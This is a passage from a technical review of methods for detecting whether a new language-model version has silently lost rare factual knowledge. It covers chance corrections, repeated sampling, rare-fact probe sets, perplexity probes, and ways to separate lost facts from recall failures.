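Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of all questions go from right to wrong. Chance losses are 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points of loss beyond chance. Harmon and colleagues use the same figures but give the result as about 6%, which doesn't follow from their formula. The example is also a little unrealistic, because it implies that no questions went from wrong to right, and lucky guessing should have produced some such changes.

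The method assumes that guesses are uniformly random and that the two versions' guesses are independent. The formula also assumes that the new version is as likely to be wrong on questions the old version guessed correctly as on the test as a whole. In practice, the new version often doesn't know the answers that the old version had to guess. Suppose the new version in the example knows nothing that the old one didn't. Both then guess on the 26.7% of questions that the old version didn't know. The old version will guess right and the new one wrong on 1/4 × 3/4 of these, which is 5% of the whole test, not 2%.

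Other errors have the opposite effect. Two related versions may tend to pick the same wrong option, so fewer answers change by luck than if they guessed independently. The adjusted figure is better than the raw count, but it is only a rough estimate.

The adjustment matters most in rare domains, where models guess more. If both versions score 30% on a four-option test, the formula predicts that 16% of answers will be lost by chance alone. The old version knew only 6.7% of the answers, so the losses from chance are more than twice the largest possible loss of knowledge. Questions without answer options avoid most of this problem.

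### Why one answer per question misleads

Besides lucky guesses, false losses can come from questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Suppose both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If each answers once, the old version will be right and the new one wrong in a quarter of comparisons, even though nothing has changed. Another quarter will show a gain. In general, if both versions have a chance *p* of answering correctly, a false loss appears with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 21% at *p* = 0.7 and 9% at *p* = 0.9.

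The chance adjustment removes only part of this apparent forgetting. On a four-option test made up entirely of these 50% questions, it subtracts 8 of the 25 points and leaves 17. Harmon and colleagues therefore advise, in the published version of their paper, computing the measure over several runs with different random seeds.

The error grows if an evaluator tests only questions that the old version once answered correctly. Some of these will be questions that it gets right only half the time and that entered the set by luck. The new version will miss about half of them even if it has lost no knowledge. The evaluator should retest the old version on the same questions alongside the new one.

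Developers can reduce this noise by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token at every step, but small differences remain. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran one four-billion-parameter model on 3,380 questions at temperature zero. Restarting the model changed the marks on 1.4% of the questions, and reordering the questions changed the marks on 1.7%. A server handles many requests together, and the grouping affects how it rounds numbers. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which may change the rest of a long calculation.

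Rane also found that a single rerun gives an unreliable estimate of this noise. When Rane compared three restarts in pairs, the number of changed marks ranged from 25 to 62. Rane recommends at least three reruns, or software that always does the arithmetic in the same order. That software removed every difference between reruns and slowed the model by about 4%, but only the model's operator can install it.

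### Testing each question for a real change

The comparison is more reliable when each version answers every question many times and is scored on how often it gets that question right. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) did this with 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using ten runs per question. It applied the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology that divides each change by its typical measurement error.

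From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The index classified 11.0% of the questions as reliably better and 10.3% as reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. Losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

These counts probably include many false changes. Cacioli used a single measurement error for all the questions in each comparison. That error was small because a model always or never gets many of the questions right, so a change of two correct answers in ten runs counted as reliable. But if a version has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, its score on that question will often differ by that much between two sets of ten runs.

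A *label-shuffling check*, similar to the one in JANUS, randomly reassigns the labels "old" and "new" to see how many changes noise can produce. In Cacioli's check, 95% of the shuffles produced at most 229 losses for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Llama actually had 270 losses and Qwen had 254, so only Llama exceeded its 95% limit.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter procedure:

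1. They asked each version every question 50 times.
2. They applied Fisher's exact test to each question. This gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the version made no difference. For a fall from 45 correct answers to 30, that probability is about 0.001.
3. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the questions.
4. They required a minimum change of 20 percentage points in the success rate.
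5. They pooled the 100 answers to each question, divided them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole analysis. They did this 1,000 times.

In at least 95% of the shuffles, the procedure found no reliable change on any question. A procedure this strict misses small declines. When Xu and Wu lowered the minimum change from 20 points to 10, the results hardly changed, so the significance test was already excluding most smaller falls. A question can count as a reliable loss in this study even if the new version still usually gets it right, as when the success rate falls from 90% to 60%.

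Label shuffling can't detect a change in testing conditions. Xu and Wu finished testing each model before they started the next, so a change in the provider's servers between tests would look like a difference between versions. Retesting the first model at the end would have checked for this.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in succession. They used 900 questions from three public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level SuperGPQA questions, 100 hard olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 IFBench tests of following exact instructions. The table shows both upgrades.

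| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score, points | Reliable gains, % of questions | Reliable losses, % of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
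| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Every row contains both gains and losses. GPT-5.5 improved on all three benchmarks, so a developer looking only at averages would have approved the upgrade and missed reliable losses on 5% to 8% of the questions.

The number of losses also depends on the baseline. Sol reliably lost 15 of the 100 mathematics problems compared with GPT-5.5, but only 5 compared with GPT-5.4. Many of the lost answers were probably ones that GPT-5.5 had gained over GPT-5.4, so a comparison with GPT-5.4 alone would not have shown them.

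Xu and Wu also checked what an evaluator would have seen with only one answer per question. Across the two upgrades in the table and the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, single answers showed 175 losses, of which 87 were reliable. They missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses in the full data. Similarly, in Cacioli's Llama comparison, single answers missed 42% of the changes that the index classed as reliable, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable.

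The marking rule can decide whether an answer counts as lost. IFBench has a strict rule and a loose one that ignores some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under the strict rule but by only 0.04 under the loose one, so almost all of the decline was in exact formatting. Such errors matter when a program has to read the output, but they aren't evidence of lost knowledge. A test of rare facts should therefore mark answers under both kinds of rule.

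These percentages are not typical of all benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose ones with *headroom*, meaning that the models got many questions right only some of the time. They tested the models on 30 questions from each candidate benchmark and required at least 35% of the questions to have an accuracy between 10% and 90% for at least one of the three models. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, did not qualify. Fewer questions would change on a test that the models have nearly mastered.

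The study also did not sample rare domains. Its random draw from SuperGPQA included 180 science questions and 135 on engineering, but only 6 on law, 4 on military science and 1 on sociology. Accuracy in military science fell by 27.5 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the largest fall of any field. With four questions, though, the average drops by 25 points if a single question goes from always right to always wrong. Running each question fifty times makes its result precise but doesn't make four questions representative of a field.

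### The cost of repeated answers

Xu and Wu collected 135,000 responses, which used about 230 million tokens. The mathematics problems were a ninth of the questions but took more than a third of the tokens, because the models wrote long solutions. Running a single stratum of 470 questions 50 times on each of two versions would require 47,000 responses.

When the number of queries is limited, asking 5,000 questions once each gives a better estimate of accuracy in a whole domain than asking 100 questions 50 times, because it covers more of the domain. But an evaluator needs repeated answers to the same question to find out which facts a new version has lost.

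As with strata, it takes fewer responses to screen everything first and retest only the worst results. The evaluator asks each version 10,000 questions three times, then asks each version the 500 questions that fell most another 50 times. This takes 110,000 responses, while asking every question 50 times would take a million. If a question's success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, three answers from each version show a decline 76% of the time, compared with 45% for a single answer from each. The final test should use only the answers from the retest.

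The comparison also requires access to the old version. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, four in five switches from a retired model happened after it had become unavailable. Users who want to compare versions should save repeated answers from the old one before it is shut down.

### Losses outside the question set

Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's behaviour could predict losses that no test question covers, using five updates of open models. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had usually been less confident about the answers that the new one lost. In random pairs of one lost and one kept answer, the lost answer had the lower confidence 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%. None of the other signals they tried worked across all tasks and updates.

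The questions that one model family loses in an update poorly predict which ones another family will lose. Cacioli found a correlation of only 0.11 between the changes in the Llama and Qwen updates on the same questions.

A comparison that finds no losses can still miss many. Suppose an evaluator picks 50 of Orphanet's 6,172 rare diseases at random and asks one question about each. If the new version loses none of the answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it has lost fewer than about 6% of such answers across the whole list, or about 360 diseases.

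## Tests built from rare facts and rare texts

An evaluator has to choose rare facts deliberately, because fifty random questions can't show which of 6,172 diseases a model has forgotten. A *probe* is a question or text chosen to test one piece of rare knowledge. To build a set of probes, the evaluator picks a measure of rarity, samples subjects at each level of rarity, writes a question with one checkable answer about each subject, and decides how to mark the responses.

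### Measuring how rare a fact is

The most direct measure, used by Kandpal and colleagues, is the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Counting them takes a great deal of computing, and few developers publish their training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views instead. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models assign to each subject's name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views are a reasonable guide for a large group of subjects but a poor one for any single subject.

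Another option is to count the facts a database holds about a subject. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) did this in *TailNLG* using Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia. They found that most of the models they tested were worse at predicting the names of subjects with few recorded facts.

These substitutes all measure how well known the subject is, but a famous subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found that for subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions asking for a name but only 47% of those asking for a year. For subjects with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Evaluators should record the type of fact as well as the subject's popularity, and compare versions within each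 type.

### PopQA and Head-to-Tail

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from random Wikidata facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person's name. They turned the facts into questions using a fixed template for each of 16 relations. They marked a response correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer. This scoring takes little effort, but a response that lists several candidates can pass, and a correct answer in an unexpected spelling fails.

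On the 4,000 least popular questions, the best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, scored 19%. Some of its correct answers were guesses. A model can often infer a person's country from their name, or guess "red" when asked for a colour. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and hardly depended on popularity. A model that had lost every rare fact of this kind could still score well on these questions, so a probe set should leave them out.

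Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects. They ranked the subjects by popularity and divided the total popularity into equal thirds. In the film database IMDb, the 767 most popular titles received a third of all votes, the next 4,113 another third, and the remaining 7.5 million the rest. Each third supplied the same number of questions. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of questions about the most popular group, 33.4% about the middle group and 19.0% about the least popular. Today's models know far more, but the design is still useful. Its main weakness for monitoring is the breadth of the last group. A new version of a model could lose the rarest films and keep the moderately obscure ones, and the group's single score would not show which had been lost.

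The set also lets a model answer "unsure" and counts those answers separately from wrong ones. Counting them together would hide whether a new version has lost knowledge or just answers "unsure" more often.

### How Li built the Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li wanted to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure town in its parameters, so the number of such facts it gets right gives a rough idea of its size. The question set has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest tier asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).

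The questions came from four sources:

| Source | Tiers 1–2 | Tiers 3–4 | Tiers 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 318 | 83 | 0 |
| Wikidata | 11 | 205 | 341 |
| Records of computer scientists | 0 | 86 | 259 |
| Written by hand or carried over | 71 | 26 | 0 |

Li first asked GPT-5 to write questions for particular tiers, varying the region and subject. About 82% of the questions belonged in the two easiest tiers, even when Li asked for harder ones. Li concludes that a model cannot write questions beyond its own knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 answered 44% of the tier 6 questions when Li tested it. It could answer many harder questions but rarely wrote them. Either way, an evaluator who asks a model to write a rare-knowledge test from memory will mostly get a test of common knowledge.

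Li took the facts for the harder tiers from outside sources, including Wikidata for universities, museums, bridges and similar subjects, chosen by page views. Each question includes an identifying detail, such as a country, because "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to several places. The researcher questions give a name and ask for the person's field plus one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a model can't earn full marks by guessing a popular field.

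Li then put every question to six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answers it correctly, or to tier 7 if none does. Another model marks the answers, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

### A filter that removes losses

Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, because such a question is probably ambiguous or has a wrong answer in the key. This filter removed about 15% of the candidates, and it makes sense for estimating size.

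This filter makes the test worse at detecting silent losses, because it deletes the questions an evaluator most needs, those about facts that an earlier model knew and a later, stronger one doesn't. Comparing Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 32B, two of the reference models, on the finished set will therefore show almost no lost answers, whatever the newer model has forgotten. Other pairs of models can still show losses on the remaining questions. But if several developers made the same change, such as removing the same kind of web page from their training text, the filter may have deleted the questions most likely to reveal the effects of that change.

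An evaluator building a test set for monitoring should use an outside measure of rarity to sort questions into tiers before testing any model. When an older model beats a newer one on a question, the evaluator should check the answer key against the sources and ask both models the question several more times. If the key is right and the difference persists, the question belongs in the set.

A monitoring set also needs most of its questions in tiers where the old version is usually right. The median model in Li's study answered about 8% of tier 7 correctly, or 16 questions out of 200, so it could lose at most 16 correct answers there. Choosing whole tiers is better than choosing individual questions that the old version once answered correctly, which would include its lucky guesses.

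Coverage matters as much. Of the 600 questions in Li's three hardest tiers, 259 are about computer scientists. Until Li revised the set, every Wikidata question in the top two tiers asked for a founding year. A new version of a model could lose much of its rare medical knowledge and still keep its score on such a test. Setting a minimum number of questions for each field would fix this.

### Facts on which sources disagree

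Most probe sets accept one answer per question, but sources often disagree about obscure facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ElephantBench to test whether models know both accounts of a disputed fact. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

They began with web pages that a standard quality filter would exclude from training data, since rare facts are more likely to appear only there. A language model compared pages that shared a topic or a name and flagged pairs that contradicted each other. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote two questions for each of the 4,127 contradictions, 8,254 in total. It worked from the documents, which avoids the problem Li had with GPT-5. A second model searched the web for independent support for both answers, and people reviewed the results. After these checks, 1,094 questions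 (13%) remained.

The team tested 32 models without web access. The best, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. It failed the other 2.4% by giving neither account or including a wrong answer. So the strongest models nearly always give at least one of the accounts, and a test with one accepted answer would miss most of the differences between them.

The results for two successive Qwen models show how much it could miss. Qwen3.5-27B gave both accounts on 19.5% of the questions, and Qwen3.6-27B on 10.2%. The share with at least one account and no error fell only from 75.0% to 71.9%, which could be chance. The newer model may still know both accounts but be more inclined to give just one, so the results are evidence of a change in its answers, not necessarily in its stored knowledge.

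Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in their collection of web pages. Models were more likely to know the fact at all when the more common account had more support, and more likely to give both accounts when the less common one had more support. These are only associations, because the collection is not any tested model's training data. But they suggest that a developer who removes low-quality pages could lose minority accounts while keeping the main ones.

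News and public information make up 39.4% of ElephantBench, and many of its disagreements are about dates or prices, where one source may be wrong. This makes it a weak test of whether a model represents real scholarly disputes, though it is a good test of whether the model has kept less common versions of a fact.

### Measuring how well a model predicts rare text

A text-based probe needs no questions. The evaluator gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each actual token, given the ones before. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities into one number:

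perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the *n* tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Measuring a model's perplexity on rare texts can detect knowledge that is weakening before any answer changes. Suppose the probability of the right word falls from 90% to 55%. A model that always picks the most probable word will still answer correctly, so its score on a question stays the same, but its perplexity rises. Texts also test terminology and style as well as facts. Specialists can contribute by collecting documents from their field, which is much less work than writing and marking questions.

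In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) collected text from 546 domains, including academic fields, online forums and programming languages, aiming for at least 100,000 tokens from each. They trained six models of one billion parameters that differed only in their training text. Three learned only from Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web, and the others from mixtures that also included sources such as books and academic papers. The three web-only models did far worse on some domains, and their perplexity there did not always improve during training. An average dominated by ordinary web pages would have hidden this, so they also report averages that give each domain in a source equal weight.

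One of the web-only models had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of academic papers and 14 on another that largely overlapped with it. The first collection kept the typesetting code for formulas, which the model had probably rarely seen. Perplexity therefore measures familiarity with a text's format as well as its subject, so the evaluator has to give both versions of a model text prepared in the same way.

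Tan, Li and Shen (2026) apply the idea to newly published text in *Uncheatable Eval*. They convert a model's probabilities into a *compression rate*, the size of the text after compression with the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. A lower rate is again better. Dividing by the original size in bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. The evaluation covered 80 models and 14 kinds of text, with 500 samples of each kind.

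Their figures include a possible silent loss. From Qwen3-8B to the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B, the average compression rate improved from 6.80% to 6.59%, and 12 of the 14 categories improved. C++ code got worse by a negligible amount. Encyclopedia articles in languages other than English worsened from 8.12% to 8.24%, which means the same text took about 1.5% more data. Part of this small change could come from a difference in how the two models split non-English text into tokens. But the category pools several languages, so it could also include a larger decline in one of them, which separate results for each language would show.

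Perplexity can also hide the loss of rare facts because it averages over all tokens. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of the distinct tokens in a model's vocabulary account for about half of the total prediction error, because they occur so often. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token article carry a rare fact. If the probability of each of those five falls from 50% to 0.5%, the model has nearly lost the fact. Yet the article's perplexity stays the same if the other 995 tokens become 2.3% more probable on average.

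*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that, among heavily compressed models, those whose perplexity rose most had also lost the most definitions of rare words. But perplexity on ordinary text could not show that the models had lost definitions in particular.

The remedy is to score only the relevant tokens. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) matches sentences from a field's papers with its technical keywords and builds hundreds of test prompts for each keyword. Pan and colleagues measured the perplexity of only the answers to their questions. For the one model whose results they show, Qwen3.6-27B, higher answer perplexity was associated with more failures, so the measure could serve as a low-compute first screen.

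Text-based probes require token probabilities, which many providers of closed models withhold from outsiders. The probes also work best on models before post-training, because training a model to hold conversations may make it worse at predicting raw documents even if it has lost no facts. A developer comparing two versions of a model should therefore test both at the same stage of training.

### Leaks, wrong answers and outdated ones

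Test questions that leak into training data can completely hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose an old version of a model answers 60% of a set correctly, and the new version would answer only 50% correctly if no questions had leaked. If a fifth of the questions have leaked, and the new version gets all of those and half of the rest right, it will also score 60%.

Publishing a test's questions makes leaks more likely but errors easier to find. Li recommends keeping the questions private but released them, which allowed Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) to audit them in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, mostly because several researchers shared a name. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and data in about four days without outside review, and later removed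 89 faulty questions. The questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* are also online with their answers.

A sensible compromise is to publish half of a test set and keep the other half private. If a new model version scores about the same as the old one on the public half but lower on the private half, the public questions have probably leaked into its training data. Testing a closed model reveals the private questions to its provider, so the evaluator should occasionally replace some of them and test both versions on the replacements.

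Testing on new text, as Uncheatable Eval does, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since new articles often repeat old ones. Developers can also search their own training data for test text. Magnusson and colleagues deleted any training document that shared a paragraph with their test text, except for code, where short lines often recur.

Errors in the answer key are a particular problem for rare facts, whose sources few people check. When Li compared Wikidata's entries for company headquarters with other sources, only about 25% were right. The others were often wrong because the company had moved. An error in the key also makes a question look rarer than it is, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong. After Li corrected several answers, those questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5.

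Some reference answers go out of date. The hand-written questions included one on the highest peak in Bangladesh, where later surveys changed the answer from Keokradong to Saka Haphong. A new version of a model that has learned the correction would seem to have lost a fact. Sun and colleagues left out facts that change, such as the last rocket launched from a site, and most subjects newer than 2020. Any question set used for years also needs a date on each answer and a regular check of every apparent loss.

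Grading errors also add noise. Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the answers and found that it agreed with human markers on 98% of a sample of 840. If the other 2% were independent errors, comparing two identical versions on 1,000 questions would still show about 20 lost answers and 20 gained ones. A grader tends to repeat the same mistake on the same answer, so these errors usually cancel out, but they may not if a new version phrases its answers differently. A person should read every answer marked as lost, which is feasible because there are usually few.

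### Rare facts and competence in a rare field

None of the probe sets above tests whether a model can use facts, for example to diagnose a patient. A model can know when an obscure museum opened and still do such tasks badly.

These tests also sample only from what databases record. Wikidata has a field for a founding year, but none for how an experienced clinician tells two similar disorders apart. Badhe and colleagues describe failures on specialist, cultural and time-dependent knowledge as still poorly understood, and tests built from database entries will do little to help explain them.

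Tests taken from practice come closer. With the patient records that Jiang and colleagues used, for example, the model has to reach a diagnosis from the findings. Pan and colleagues also cite LPFQA, a 2025 test drawn from professional forums. Such questions are harder to mark and to produce in large numbers, so they can't replace thousands of simple probes.

An evaluator can test the same knowledge in both directions. For each of 200 rare diseases, one question names the disease and asks for its main features, and another describes a patient and asks for the disease. If a new version of the model does worse on both, it may have lost the facts themselves. If only the second score falls, the model can still state the facts but has become worse at using them. A specialist should write the patient descriptions, since a model writing from memory would tend to describe the textbook case, which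 is the easiest to recognise.

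## Telling lost knowledge from knowledge the model does not produce

Suppose a grader marks an answer from a new version of a model wrong, though the previous version correctly named the gene for the same rare disease. The new version's parameters may no longer store the fact. They may also still store it, but the model fails to produce it, declines to answer, or answers correctly in a form that the grader rejects. An accuracy score does not distinguish these four cases. *Encoding* means that the parameters store a fact, *recall* means that the model produces it when asked, and *abstention* means declining to answer.

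| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects the form of the answer | A person reads the answer | The content is correct |
| The model abstains | Ask again and require a best guess | The guess is right more often than chance |
| The model stores the fact but does not recall it | Supply the original passage, or let the model reason first | The right answer appears only with help |
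| The model no longer stores the fact | Give both versions all the tests above | The old version passes and the new one fails them all |

The evaluator should check the grader first, because a grader that rejects correct answers will make the results of every later test unreliable. Both versions of the model should get the same tests, since help may improve the old version's answers too.

### Answers in the wrong form

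In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on eight benchmarks, in English and in Bengali translation. They marked every response twice, once with an exact-match rule that accepted only responses beginning with the expected answer, and once with a language model that judged the meaning. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 46% in English and 64% in Bengali by exact match, but 94% and 88% with the language model as judge. About half of its English responses did not begin with any of the answer options. A new version of a model that reasons longer before answering could seem to lose knowledge for the same reason.

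A high share of responses that don't start with a valid answer is a simple warning sign. When this share was below 5% in both languages, the two marking methods agreed on the gap between the languages to within about 5 points.

These failures can also occur mainly in one language. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that a program for extracting answers failed on 98% of one small model's Korean responses but only 13% of its English ones. Better extraction brought the failure rate below 15% for every model.

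Looser marking can accept wrong answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, based on whether either the answer or the reference answer contained the other, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

### Answers the model declines to give

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. A model's abstention rate therefore seems to depend far more on its general readiness to decline than on whether a correct option is available.

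Like Head-to-Tail, *KGHaluBench* (2026) counts declined answers separately. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of subjects correctly. Llama declined more often, so it described 30% falsely, compared with 59% for Gemma.

If a model starts refusing questions it used to answer correctly, it may have become more cautious about facts it still knows, or it may have forgotten them and be right to decline. Requiring a best guess helps to tell which. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of a set of logic problems right when it had to answer. When it could answer "Unknown", it did so on 69.4% of them, so at least 31% of all the problems were ones it declined but could get right. Across the study, removing the "Unknown" option recovered about 66% of the answers lost by offering it. If the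 problems had only two possible answers, guessing alone would recover half. A correct guess is much better evidence of knowledge on an open question, such as the name of a gene.

Li's score for Claude Opus fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8, but the model may not have lost knowledge. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, and the order of the versions largely reverses if wrong answers lose marks. This shows that the later versions make fewer errors, but researchers would have to force them to guess to find out whether they still know the facts.

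### How WikiProfile separates encoding from recall

After ruling out format and abstention, the evaluator has to find out whether the model still stores the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research and the Technion, presents a benchmark for this called WikiProfile. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's parameters, but WikiProfile needs only the model's written answers. It covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, for example, that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

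Each fact has ten questions:

- Two test encoding. Both supply the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. The model completes the sentence in one, and answers a direct question in the other.
- Four test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

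Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models eight times, with and without *thinking*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and *knows* the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. The results sort facts into five profiles:

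| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% without thinking and 11–12% with it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall without it. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that they did not encode, which suggests that the encoding questions detect stored facts.

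Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points.

The definitions probably exaggerate this contrast, because passing at least one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, with independent results. It would count as encoding 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 66% and 41%. Rarity would seem to harm recall far more than encoding, although it lowered the chance of passing every question by the same 10 percentage points. Real results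 are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller.

Some recall failures remain under an easier standard. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it failed at least one for about 17%, even though these questions ask for the same answer as the encoding test. The pass rate was 74% for questions in the reverse direction, yet most models scored no lower on reverse questions when they were multiple-choice. Similarly, a model that fails to diagnose a rare disease from a patient's findings may have encoded the link but be unable to recall it in that direction.

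The passage might also help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that seemed guessable. An evaluator could measure any remaining effect by using passages about events that happened after the model's training data ends.

### Do storage or recall limits explain errors on rare facts?

Accuracy on Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer open models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li concludes that parameter count limits how many rare facts a model can store, while Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models store nearly everything but fail at recall.

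Both can be right, because they tested very different facts. Even WikiProfile's rare facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Li's hardest questions include ones about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. A large model could store almost all of WikiProfile's facts and very few of those needed to answer Li's hardest questions.

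Model size also matters on WikiProfile, where Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts with one billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion. Most likely, parameter count limits how rare a fact a model can store, and recall determines how many of its stored facts it produces.

Li's results with thinking mostly fit this account. Thinking helped most in the middle tiers and did not help in the hardest one, as expected if most of the hardest facts were never stored. But the tiers do not sharply separate stored facts from missing ones. With thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on the second-hardest tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Unless the model also declined to answer less often, it must have stored many quite rare facts that it could not recall without thinking.

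Li scored only the answers that models produced, so the models may still store some of the facts that seem to be missing but fail to recall them. Giving models the source passages for those facts would test this. Until someone does, a frontier model that no longer gives a Wikipedia-level fact is more likely to have failed to recall it than to have lost it, but a fact found in only a handful of specialist papers could easily be gone from the model.

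### Recovering an answer without teaching it

Turning on thinking is the easiest recovery test for a user to run. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why thinking helps with simple facts that need no calculation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of hard questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps by itself. Related facts also help, since most of the benefit remained when the researchers gave the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning and switched thinking off. But reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer, so a wrong answer after thinking does not show that the fact is gone.

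*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models a smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Some of these corrections could be guesses, since anyone told that an Olympic host city begins with "P" might say Paris.

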